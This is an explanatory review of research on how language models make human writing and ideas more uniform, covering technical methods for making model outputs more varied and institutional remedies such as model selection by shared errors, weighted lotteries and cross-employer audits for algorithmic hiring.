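*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion paper, makes the much broader claim that language models threaten the differences in language, perspective and reasoning that creativity and group intelligence depend on. Grimmett's news article is about this paper.

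The data support the first part of this claim, about expression. Experiments and published texts both show more uniform wording, and the experiments show that AI is a cause. There is also evidence that ideas become more uniform, but it comes mostly from short tasks such as writing stories and essays. There is less evidence that people come to think alike. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with a model that favored one side of an issue moved people's views toward that side, but the researchers had chosen the side deliberately. Juzek cites studies in which AI-favored words also became more common in unscripted speech. Since speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text, this suggests that people pick up its vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they adopt its reasoning.

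The similarity of people's writing doesn't measure their collective intelligence. Ten colleagues could have the same chatbot polish their reports and still forecast next year's sales independently, so their average forecast would be as accurate as before. The average would become less accurate only if the chatbot also influenced the forecasts, and the one attempt to measure this on Metaculus found no clear effect. To test properly whether AI affects collective intelligence, researchers would have to assign whole groups to work with or without AI and compare how well the groups solve problems.

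Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, doubts that uniformity will spread so far, arguing that culture resists it. His view is plausible because people can avoid common answers when they have an incentive to, as the participants in Ballestero and colleagues' games did, and writers whose work sounds like everyone else's have such an incentive. According to Nature's *AI can 'same-ify' human expression*, some writers have kept distinctive styles, possibly because they value authenticity more than efficiency. But the article also suggests that people who never use a chatbot may start to imitate AI-influenced writing because it seems normal. The existing data can't show which tendency is stronger, because the experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks and Juzek's news data end in 2024, when audiences had had little time to tire of the new style.

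Evidence from science on what people choose to think about is mixed. *AI won’t fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers, but the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Another study found that AI-powered search led researchers to newer papers and to books, while traditional search favored older and frequently cited work (Euronews, 2025). Its first author, Keigo Kusumegi, said that people who use language models are "connecting to more diverse knowledge".

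Both results can be true, because individual scientists can read more widely while scientists as a group concentrate on fewer topics. But the study of 41 million papers concerns AI as a research tool, not as a writing aid. Such tools work best where data is plentiful, which could draw scientists to the same topics even if the tools never suggested an idea or wrote a sentence.

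## Tests of ways to make a model's answers more varied

If a chatbot's repetitive suggestions make people's writing more alike, more varied suggestions should reduce that effect. Users can try to get them by changing a setting or rewording a prompt. Developers can also change how they train the model, which costs more but affects everyone who uses it.

### Raising the temperature

A model picks each word at random, according to a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how evenly those probabilities are spread. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes rare words more likely.

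Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, but most of those words are unsuitable. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 90%, nine other good words have 1% each, and 10,000 unsuitable words share the last 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the nine good alternatives rise from 9% to 18% in total, but the unsuitable words rise from 1% to 43%. The more training has concentrated probability on the most likely word, the higher the temperature needed to bring back the good alternatives, and the more often the model also picks unsuitable words.

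Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit on how much variety temperature can add. They assume that the probability of each next word falls geometrically with its rank, and that all suitable words rank above unsuitable ones. If nearly every output must be acceptable, each point where the model has a choice cuts the achievable variety roughly in half or more. After ten such points, the effective number of different outputs is at most about a thousandth of the number of acceptable ones.

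Filters that discard low-ranked words help somewhat. One test required at least 80% of outputs to be acceptable and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Temperature alone scored 0.25, the best ordinary filter scored 0.33, and an artificial filter given the acceptable words for the first two steps scored 0.40. These differences are modest compared with the variation between trials, but they suggest that the model can produce good alternatives that it does not produce under the usual settings.

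### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs only a prompt, so it works with any chatbot. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, there are two steps:

1. Ask the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each.
2. Draw one of the answers at random, using the stated probabilities.

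Suppose the model gives its five jokes probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If two people each draw a joke from this list using those probabilities, they will get the same one about a quarter of the time. If they had each asked for a single joke, they might have got the same one nearly every time.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a tuned model still gives its most typical response to this prompt, but that this response is a whole distribution, which can resemble the one the model learned before post-training. They tested this by asking for US states. Direct requests kept producing states such as California and Texas. With this prompt, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The method can therefore restore the variety of the training text, along with its imbalances.

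Verbalized Sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, across models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. It raised human ratings by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. More capable models gained more. Users can also ask only for answers below a probability threshold, such as 10%, and lowering it increases variety further. Very long lists reduced quality, so the researchers usually requested a few answers at a time.

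The probabilities may not be why Verbalized Sampling works. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the method with asking a model to list every answer it could think of. They scored each set of answers by adding the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the highest possible total. With 50 answers per open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 11.0% for plain lists, 8.7% when also asked for probabilities, and 7.3% with a version of the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 10.0%, 9.2% and 9.1%.

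This comparison covers two older models and evaluates whole lists, whereas a user of Verbalized Sampling may want only one answer from the list. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from requesting several answers together, because the model then has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them.

Listing lowers the quality of answers. The table shows averages for 18 open models that each gave 50 answers to real chatbot queries. A reward model scored quality from 1 to 10.

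| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two at a time | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Answers also got worse toward the end of a list, and on another set of questions, listed answers were only about a third as long as answers requested one at a time. A list is more useful for someone who wants many possible book titles than for someone who wants one well-developed plot.

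### Rewording the prompt

A user can also ask for one answer, as usual, but word the request differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this when they re-examined the "Artificial Hivemind" study. That study found that answers stayed similar under min-p, a filter meant to increase variety, and concluded that the remedy must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one filter's failure is little evidence about other methods. They add that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling.

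In one test, 15 models wrote metaphors about 12 topics in response to a plain request and five rewordings chosen in advance. One rewording asked for an original metaphor without clichés. Another told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something different. The most effective rewording asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery.

The researchers measured variety by estimating how many independent directions the answers' embeddings spread over. With the poet prompt, this number rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for an average model's own answers, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for the answers of all 15 models together. Longer answers did not explain the gains, since the most effective prompt produced the shortest ones.

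The evidence that rewording produces new ideas is weaker. A model sorted the answers by their main idea, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that the sorting model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may be original and others muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether quality rose or fell.

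### Why prompting recovers only part of the variety

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without changing the model's training. They tested this by switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, not by asking for several answers or for unusual ones. Their results therefore cannot rule out that such prompts help, although their conclusion seems to contradict the results for prompts.

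The two findings are compatible because a model has a different distribution of answers for every prompt. Training may narrow each distribution, so repeating one prompt yields little variety. Another prompt's distribution may be just as narrow but centered on other answers. A user who combines answers from several prompts can therefore recover some of the variety while each distribution stays narrow.

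In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared stories from base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Asking for several different stories in one conversation made the post-trained models' stories more varied, but still less varied than those of their base versions. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but post-training generally reversed this trend. The 66.8% figure from Zhang and colleagues is also a partial recovery.

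Users don't necessarily have to know which words make answers more varied, because a company can add them to each request automatically. It could also have the model reason in different languages. When Xu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, the combined answers covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

### Training on rare good answers

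Ordinary preference tuning often trains a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also consider how rare each answer is. For each prompt, they sample many answers, score them with a reward model, and set aside a group of good answers and a group of poor ones. They then use direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the rarest answer in the good group over the most common answer in the poor group.

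Suppose the good group contains two metaphors that compare time to a river, scoring 9.5 and 9.0, and one that compares it to a pickpocket, scoring 8.2. Ordinary selection would choose the river metaphor that scored 9.5, while this method chooses the pickpocket. A developer decides how far below the top score an answer may fall and still count as good, which determines how much quality can be given up for variety.

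Researchers tested their method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time when asked to invent a person. The method made the invented names, birthplaces and occupations up to 30% more varied than the original model's. Compared with those from ordinary preference tuning, they were up to 45.6% more varied and of better quality. On story tasks, variety rose by 74.6%, while judges preferred the stories about as often as those from standard methods.

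The test with invented people suited the method. Training and evaluation used the same prompt, and any answer in the correct format earned full marks, so favoring rare answers did not reduce the reward. The method also depends on its reward model. If that model gives low scores to unfamiliar ideas, as typicality bias would cause it to, the most original answers may never enter the good group.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

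Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy for majority amplification called Soft Preference Learning. It gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the deduction for previously unlikely answers (cross-entropy) and the bonus for variety (entropy), so training maximizes

(average of R(y)) + λ × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

The best solution is

P\*(y) proportional to P₀(y)^(β/λ) × exp(R(y)/λ).

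Setting λ (lambda) equal to β gives the usual objective. Raising λ while β stays fixed weakens the pull toward both the raters' preferred answers and the starting model's most likely answers. In the earlier example with a 60% majority and a β of 0.1, the majority's share of the tuned model's answers falls from 98% to 88% when λ is 0.2, and to 60%, the same as among the raters, when λ is 1.

The ratio λ/β acts like a temperature for complete answers. Ordinary temperature changes each word's probabilities separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. The new method keeps the ranking of complete answers by probability the same, so the best answer remains the most likely.

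Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct by asking for two-sentence stories about a doctor. After ordinary tuning, the model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced other names but also many non-words. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 added about as much variety as the higher temperature did, with much less damage to the text. It also improved accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model had several attempts.

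Quality still declined at high values of λ. The best results came from settings well short of reproducing the raters' split, perhaps because amplifying the majority's preference also filters out some of the raters' mistakes.

### Rewarding variety during reinforcement learning

Developers can also make variety part of the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called DARLING. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a classifier predicts which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by a measure of how much it differs from the rest.

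For example, suppose six of eight answers compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a glacier, and all have a quality of 0.8. Each river answer differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 2/7, or about 0.23. The thief and glacier answers differ from all the others, so each gets the full 0.8. If the glacier answer had been gibberish with a quality of 0.1, its reward would have been only 0.1, less than that of a river answer. Because the scores are multiplied, the model can't get much reward for an answer that is merely strange. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the researchers report that this method produced both higher quality and more variety than rewarding quality alone.

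Newer methods also let the model switch between kinds of answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond in a different mode to each of several special markers. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the prompt collection of the same name, makes several correct approaches available before reinforcement learning starts. On mathematics and programming tasks, this preserved variety that standard supervised fine-tuning would have removed, so the model had more approaches to learn from.

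### Keeping the plan separate from the answer

Springer and colleagues go back further, to the training of the base model. They reason that post-training should change how a model writes about a subject without narrowing the range of subjects. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three steps:

1. During initial training, each document comes with a short description of its content. A passage from a novel might have the topic "family relationships" and the action "departure".
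2. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees a prompt, a description and an answer, but learns only to write the answer. The training program ignores its errors in predicting the description.
3. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a description and then a story to match.

Since fine-tuning never directly teaches the model which descriptions to write, the descriptions should stay about as varied as in the base model. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between standard fine-tuning and the base model on stories. It also produced more variety on three other sets of prompts and offered a better combination of variety and quality than standard fine-tuning.

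The main drawback is that the developer has to add descriptions to the original training text and cannot simply apply the method to a finished model. The researchers focused on supervised fine-tuning, so later preference tuning might still make the answers less varied.

### When variety is useful

Variety is useful when a reader wants a story, but a patient who asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug needs the correct figure. Suppose a model lists five doses and assigns a probability of 80% to the correct one and 5% to each of the others. Drawing from the list according to these probabilities would give about a fifth of patients a wrong dose. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy or safety in their tests, but a model still should not answer such a question with a random draw.

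Varied reasoning can help even when a question has one correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the version with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and by 7 points for the other. Different methods are less likely to lead to the same wrong result, so agreement between them is better evidence that an answer is correct.

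A single setting for variety therefore won't suit every request. Jain and colleagues, who sorted tasks into eight types, propose a method that adjusts for the type. It is meant to vary the plot of a story or the method used to solve a mathematics problem, but leave factual answers alone. The system must identify the type of task correctly, which could be hard when a request mixes facts with advice.

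### Preference data from a wider range of people

On contested questions, it also matters whose views the answers represent. A model could score well on variety by describing one political position in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues warn that their measures do not show which perspectives have disappeared.

One remedy is to collect preferences from more kinds of people. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere did this for the Community Alignment dataset (2025), which contains comparisons by people in five countries. They also deliberately made the candidate answers different. If all the candidates express the same values, raters who disagree about values cannot show it.

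Broader data won't help much if training merges everyone's choices into a single reward, because the usual objective will still amplify the majority's view. Developers would have to preserve the split in people's preferences, for example by raising λ in Soft Preference Learning, or train the model to answer for particular groups, as Skobelev and colleagues did in their survey experiments.

Developers could also draw the sample answers for supervised fine-tuning from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues advise against using only one or two models as teachers. But the two main lines of Olmo 3 ended up with similarly varied answers even though one was trained on broader data, so the researchers suspect that developers will also have to change the training objective.

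### Varied answers from a shared set

These methods mostly aim to make each model less repetitive, which doesn't necessarily make different models less likely to share mistakes. Suppose two companies' models always give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions and are right on the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 1. Now suppose each model instead draws its answers independently at random from a shared set for each question. If half of the draws on that 20% are correct, the correlation falls to about 0.44. If every answer in the shared set is wrong, the correlation remains 1 however different the answers look, as when ten varied business plans all rest on the same false assumption about customers.

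Schaeffer and colleagues' results show a similar limit. The poet prompt increased the spread of an average model's own answers by 66%, but it increased the spread between the models' average answers by only 26%, and on another measure the spread between models did not increase. Telling every model to avoid the obvious answer can also lead them all to the same second choice, as happened in Collier's test of everyday advice.

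Tieman and Markou compared 38 models and found that variety on open questions does not reliably indicate independence on factual ones. A developer who wants to reduce shared mistakes would therefore have to measure them directly, by comparing the model's errors with those of competing models before and after changing the model.

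## Institutional remedies: several models, random selection and audits

Employers, banks and public agencies can decide which models to combine and how to turn scores into decisions, although most of them can't retrain the models they buy. Regulators can check the results.

### Choosing models by shared errors

Switching to a different vendor helps little if both vendors' models make the same mistakes. In the résumé test by Kim and colleagues, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 when the models came from different companies. It was only about 0.02 higher when they came from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. By the formula for effective advisers, ten models from ten companies are equivalent to 1.45 independent models, and ten from one company to 1.42.

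A second model still helps somewhat. Averaging two equally accurate scores whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 reduces the typical error by about 9%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent. The real gain may be larger than 9%, because errors in the human ratings account for part of the measured correlation.

The gain is larger across a whole market. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, replacing a single shared model with randomly chosen ones cut the share of applicants who got no interview from 75% to about 20%. Whether the models came from one company or several made much less difference.

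Brand names are a poor guide to which models to combine. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong option on 97% of the leaderboard questions that both got wrong, which their common origin explains. The Google and Writer models mentioned earlier did so even more often, though they have no publicly stated connection.

An institution can instead test models on past cases with known answers and count the errors they share. Suppose model A makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the institution wants a second model to check it. A person will review every case where the two disagree.

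| Second model | Its own errors | Errors shared with A | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 130 | 40 | 150 |

If the reviewer settles every disagreement correctly, 70 errors remain with B and 40 with C. C is therefore the better choice, even though it is less accurate, provided the institution can carry out 90 more reviews.

The test cases have to resemble the institution's own cases, and the institution has to repeat the test when a vendor updates its model. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track shared errors continuously, since they already hold the necessary data. Tracking shared errors is harder for employers because they seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

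### Where human judgment adds independence

A human reviewer adds the most independent information by judging a case before seeing the model's score. The reviewer also has to see cases the model would reject. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that when there were fewer applications, applicants whom an algorithm ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time. When a position draws thousands of applications, recruiters can't read every application, but they can read a random sample of the ones the model rejects.

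Suppose a model rejects 1,000 applicants, and recruiters read 50 of those applications without seeing the scores. If they want to interview five of the 50, the model has probably rejected about 100 people whom the recruiters would have interviewed. Those five people get another chance, and the recruiters can estimate how often they disagree with the model.

Human involvement doesn't always improve decisions. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations brought in better or less traditional applicants. They also cite one in which people who saw algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgments than people working alone.

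### Training separate models on one dataset

Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with only one dataset can train a separate, accurate model for each of several firms, so that the models seldom all misjudge the same person.

Separate training runs on the same data help only if errors come from random choices during training, not from an unrepresentative dataset. Suppose a training method misjudges a particular applicant 10% of the time. Three runs would all misjudge the applicant 0.1% of the time if random choices are the cause, but up to 10% of the time if the dataset is the cause.

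The main guarantee applies to methods whose errors come mostly from these random choices. Two runs that make the same random choices on different datasets must reach the same decision about the applicant with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single run misjudges the applicant, and suppose it is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that all k models misjudge the applicant is at most

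(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and three models, this limit is 0.21³, or about 0.9%, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. The stability requirement makes models' errors more varied because it means the dataset hardly affects the decision. The random choices must then cause most of the errors, and each firm's run makes new ones.

The proof assumes that every case has a correct yes-or-no answer and that the records are independent draws from the population. It also does not cover people whom the method misjudges at least half the time. These people can make up as much as 20% of the population even if the method has an error rate of at most 5% in 95% of its runs, and they may include those most at risk of systemic rejection.

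Stability also requires a lot of data. The amount needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million in this example. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to give each firm its own data unless a developer needs stability for another reason. Three models trained on independent datasets would all misjudge the applicant 0.1% of the time, using only three times as much data. If no more data is available, splitting the existing records can still reduce shared errors, though each model then trains on less data.

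No method can recover information that is missing from the data, but more data makes such gaps less likely. In the earlier example of a group that makes up one in 1,000 applicants, the chance that the data include no one from the group falls from 37% with 1,000 records to 0.7% with 5,000.

Language models add another difficulty, because firms often adapt the same base model. Suppose half of all possible base models give each firm that adapts them an independent 20% chance of misjudging an applicant, and the other half give no chance of it. Two firms will both misjudge the applicant 2% of the time if they adapt the same base model, compared with 1% if they choose their base models independently. Cohen and colleagues prove their results for yes-or-no decisions and leave rankings and generated text to future work.

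### Weighted lotteries

An institution can also change how it uses a model's scores. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that when more people deserve a good than can receive it, fairness often requires a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims.

The idea of a claim comes from the philosopher John Broome, who uses the word for a good that a person is owed as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. Always choosing the first patient would ignore the second patient's almost equal claim. A weighted lottery gives both a chance of receiving the kidney, which Broome regards as the next best thing to the kidney itself.

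Jain and colleagues add an argument based on uncertainty. A score is an estimate, so a fixed cutoff can turn a small error into certain rejection. If many institutions use similar scores, they repeat the error. Early errors can also compound, because someone who wins one opportunity often becomes a stronger candidate for the next.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery would sometimes pass over someone with a far stronger claim. It would be very unfair, for example, if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives places outright to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

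Suppose two employers use the same scores to screen the same 100 applicants, and each has 20 interview places. Under a fixed cutoff, both interview the same 20 people. Under a partial lottery, each interviews the top ten and fills its other ten places by drawing at random from the next 20. If those 20 applicants have nearly equal scores, each of them has about a 50% chance of an interview with each employer.

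| Applicant's rank | At least one interview, fixed cutoff | At least one interview, partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100% | 100% |
| 11–20 | 100% | 75% |
| 21–30 | 0% | 75% |
| 31–100 | 0% | 0% |

About 25 people now get an interview instead of 20. A strong applicant whom the scores wrongly rank 25th has a good chance of an interview, but one wrongly ranked 60th still has no chance. The employers also have to draw separately, because if their vendor ran one draw for both, they would again interview the same 20 people.

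### The cost in accuracy

In simulations by Jain and colleagues, a partial lottery that lowered decision-makers' expected benefit by about 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers.

They also used Swiss unemployment records from 2003 to test how well lotteries would direct help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Among the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, only 63.3% were out of work that long, compared with 44% of people chosen at random. Filling half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered the 63.3% share by just 0.8 percentage points.

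Another version aimed the lottery at people whose predictions were unstable. The researchers trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the training data. Anyone all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the rest entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had ranked them there. For one type of model, the lottery filled 32% of places, with a loss of 0.2 points. The same amount of randomness near the cutoff led to a loss of 0.6 points.

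Jain and colleagues compared the choices with what later happened to people and found a small loss of accuracy. Because they used actual outcomes, the loss is real, although they suggest it may be illusory given how uncertain the scores are. The loss grows disproportionately as a lottery covers more places. A small loss may be acceptable when choosing whom to interview, since employers can still judge applicants before hiring, but harder to accept when allocating organs.

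### Other objections to lotteries

Creel makes a further case for lotteries in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. She prefers that each firm randomize. Hedden and Raghavan's general reply about screening applies here too. In the example with two employers, five more people get interviews, but the number of jobs stays the same. Creel's case is therefore strongest if interviews are valuable in themselves, or if repeated lotteries keep the same people from losing every time.

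Lotteries also make hiring decisions harder to account for. An employer can't give a rejected applicant any reason, other than the draw, why someone with the same score was chosen, and a manager could pass off favoritism as luck. The employer can reduce the risk of favoritism by publishing the rules in advance and recording the random numbers, so that an auditor can repeat the draw. The auditor would also have to check the scores, because a lottery weighted by biased scores still favors the same groups.

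Applicants may feel that a draw disregards their effort. One reply is that when scores are noisy, luck already decides who comes 20th and who comes 21st, and a lottery only makes this visible. But Broome's theory is about what people are owed, so it doesn't predict how applicants would feel about a draw. Employers could find out by running both systems and surveying the applicants.

Human inconsistency already adds some randomness, since judges often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions in similar cases. Jain and colleagues do not consider this an adequate substitute, because human biases tend to concentrate bad outcomes on the same marginalized groups. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a separate judgment of the facts.

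Some institutions have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments and places at public schools and medical schools, which shows that lotteries are practical. But the evidence that they reduce the harm from shared algorithms comes only from simulations and past records.

### Competition as a source of variety

Competition may lead institutions to choose differently from one another without any new rule. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI tools to create content and earn less when they duplicate one another.

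Suppose two publishers ask the same tool for a book idea. One idea is worth 3 and the other 2, and publishers who choose the same idea split its value. A publisher without a rival would always choose the better idea. If a publisher has a rival that chooses the better idea 80% of the time, it can expect 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8 from the better idea and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 from the other. Neither publisher can then gain by changing its behavior, so both choose the better idea 80% of the time.

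The expected total value is 3.6, compared with 3 if both always chose the better idea. It would be highest, at 3.8, if each chose the better idea only 60% of the time. The publishers fall short of this because a publisher that switches to the other idea gains nothing from sparing its rival from having to share. Raghavan proves that more competitors or heavier penalties for duplication increase variety, but never beyond the level best for society.

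Users in this model can make a tool's answers more or less varied but can't change which answers it ranks higher. A less accurate tool can therefore attract users by ranking answers differently. Raghavan tested six small language models on 25 rounds of Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish starting with S. In the main tests, players who gave the same answer split the point. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. With enough competitors, Phi-3.5 scored higher because it had more valid answers to choose from, although a benchmark that checks one answer at a time would have ranked Llama 3.1 above it.

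Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets. This is more plausible for publishers than for employers, who seldom learn how good the applicants they rejected were and may not notice what they lose by copying their rivals. The conclusion doesn't apply to a patient asking for medical advice, who loses nothing if other patients get the same answer. Competition also can't create much variety if all the available tools tend to give similar answers.

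### Limits on market share

Creel and Hellman propose making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. Such dominance is a realistic concern, since Bommasani and colleagues report that, as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from the vendor HireVue.

A cap on market share would prevent the extreme case in which one model screens everybody. But five vendors with 20% of the market each would satisfy the cap even if they all adapted the same base model, and a single vendor could supply models that reject different people. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues warn that standard measures of market concentration do not accurately measure systemic rejection. A cap could also force some employers to use a less accurate system. None of the evidence on monoculture comes from a market with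 such a cap, so the effects of one are unknown.

### Audits across employers

Auditors usually test one system at a time, which can't reveal systemic rejection. Combining several employers' totals doesn't reveal it either. Suppose two employers each pass 50 of the same 100 applicants. Their combined pass rate is 50% whether they pass the same 50, so that the other 50 are rejected by both, or opposite halves, so that nobody is. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need records that link each person's results across employers.

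Bommasani and colleagues make four recommendations based on their study of pymetrics. The simplest is for regulators and auditors to measure racial disparities separately for each position, because the vendor's overall figures hid them.

They also want government agencies to look for systemic rejection. Large US employers already report workforce demographics, but only as totals, and the people rejected everywhere may have no legally protected trait in common. Agencies could use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, or monitor unemployment and the length of job searches. The unemployment rate would be a weak signal if the number of jobs is fixed.

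Their third recommendation is to track how many employers depend on the same vendors. An outage at a shared vendor could also delay hiring at thousands of employers, and competitors that pool data through one vendor may compete less for workers.

Finally, they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Voluntary access is fragile, and Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from cooperating.

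Their study is a trial of a cross-employer audit, though it covers only one vendor. Its simulation ran the same people through 495 of that vendor's programs. Auditors could use a similar method to compare vendors, submitting the same sample of applicants to several vendors' systems without linking employers' confidential records.

### Existing laws

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. Research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it covers them. The city's guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its example appears to combine all of that data, which can hide disparities in individual positions.

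A 2025 federal executive order called for scrutiny of the legal principle that a hiring practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. Bommasani and colleagues consider its consequences for US employment policy unclear.

The EU's AI Act will impose stricter duties on hiring systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among high-risk uses. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, an amendment adopted in May has since postponed them to December 2, 2027.

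One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only the standard on quality management was available. Because the Act regulates individual systems, authorities would still have to compare several systems' decisions to find applicants whom they all reject.
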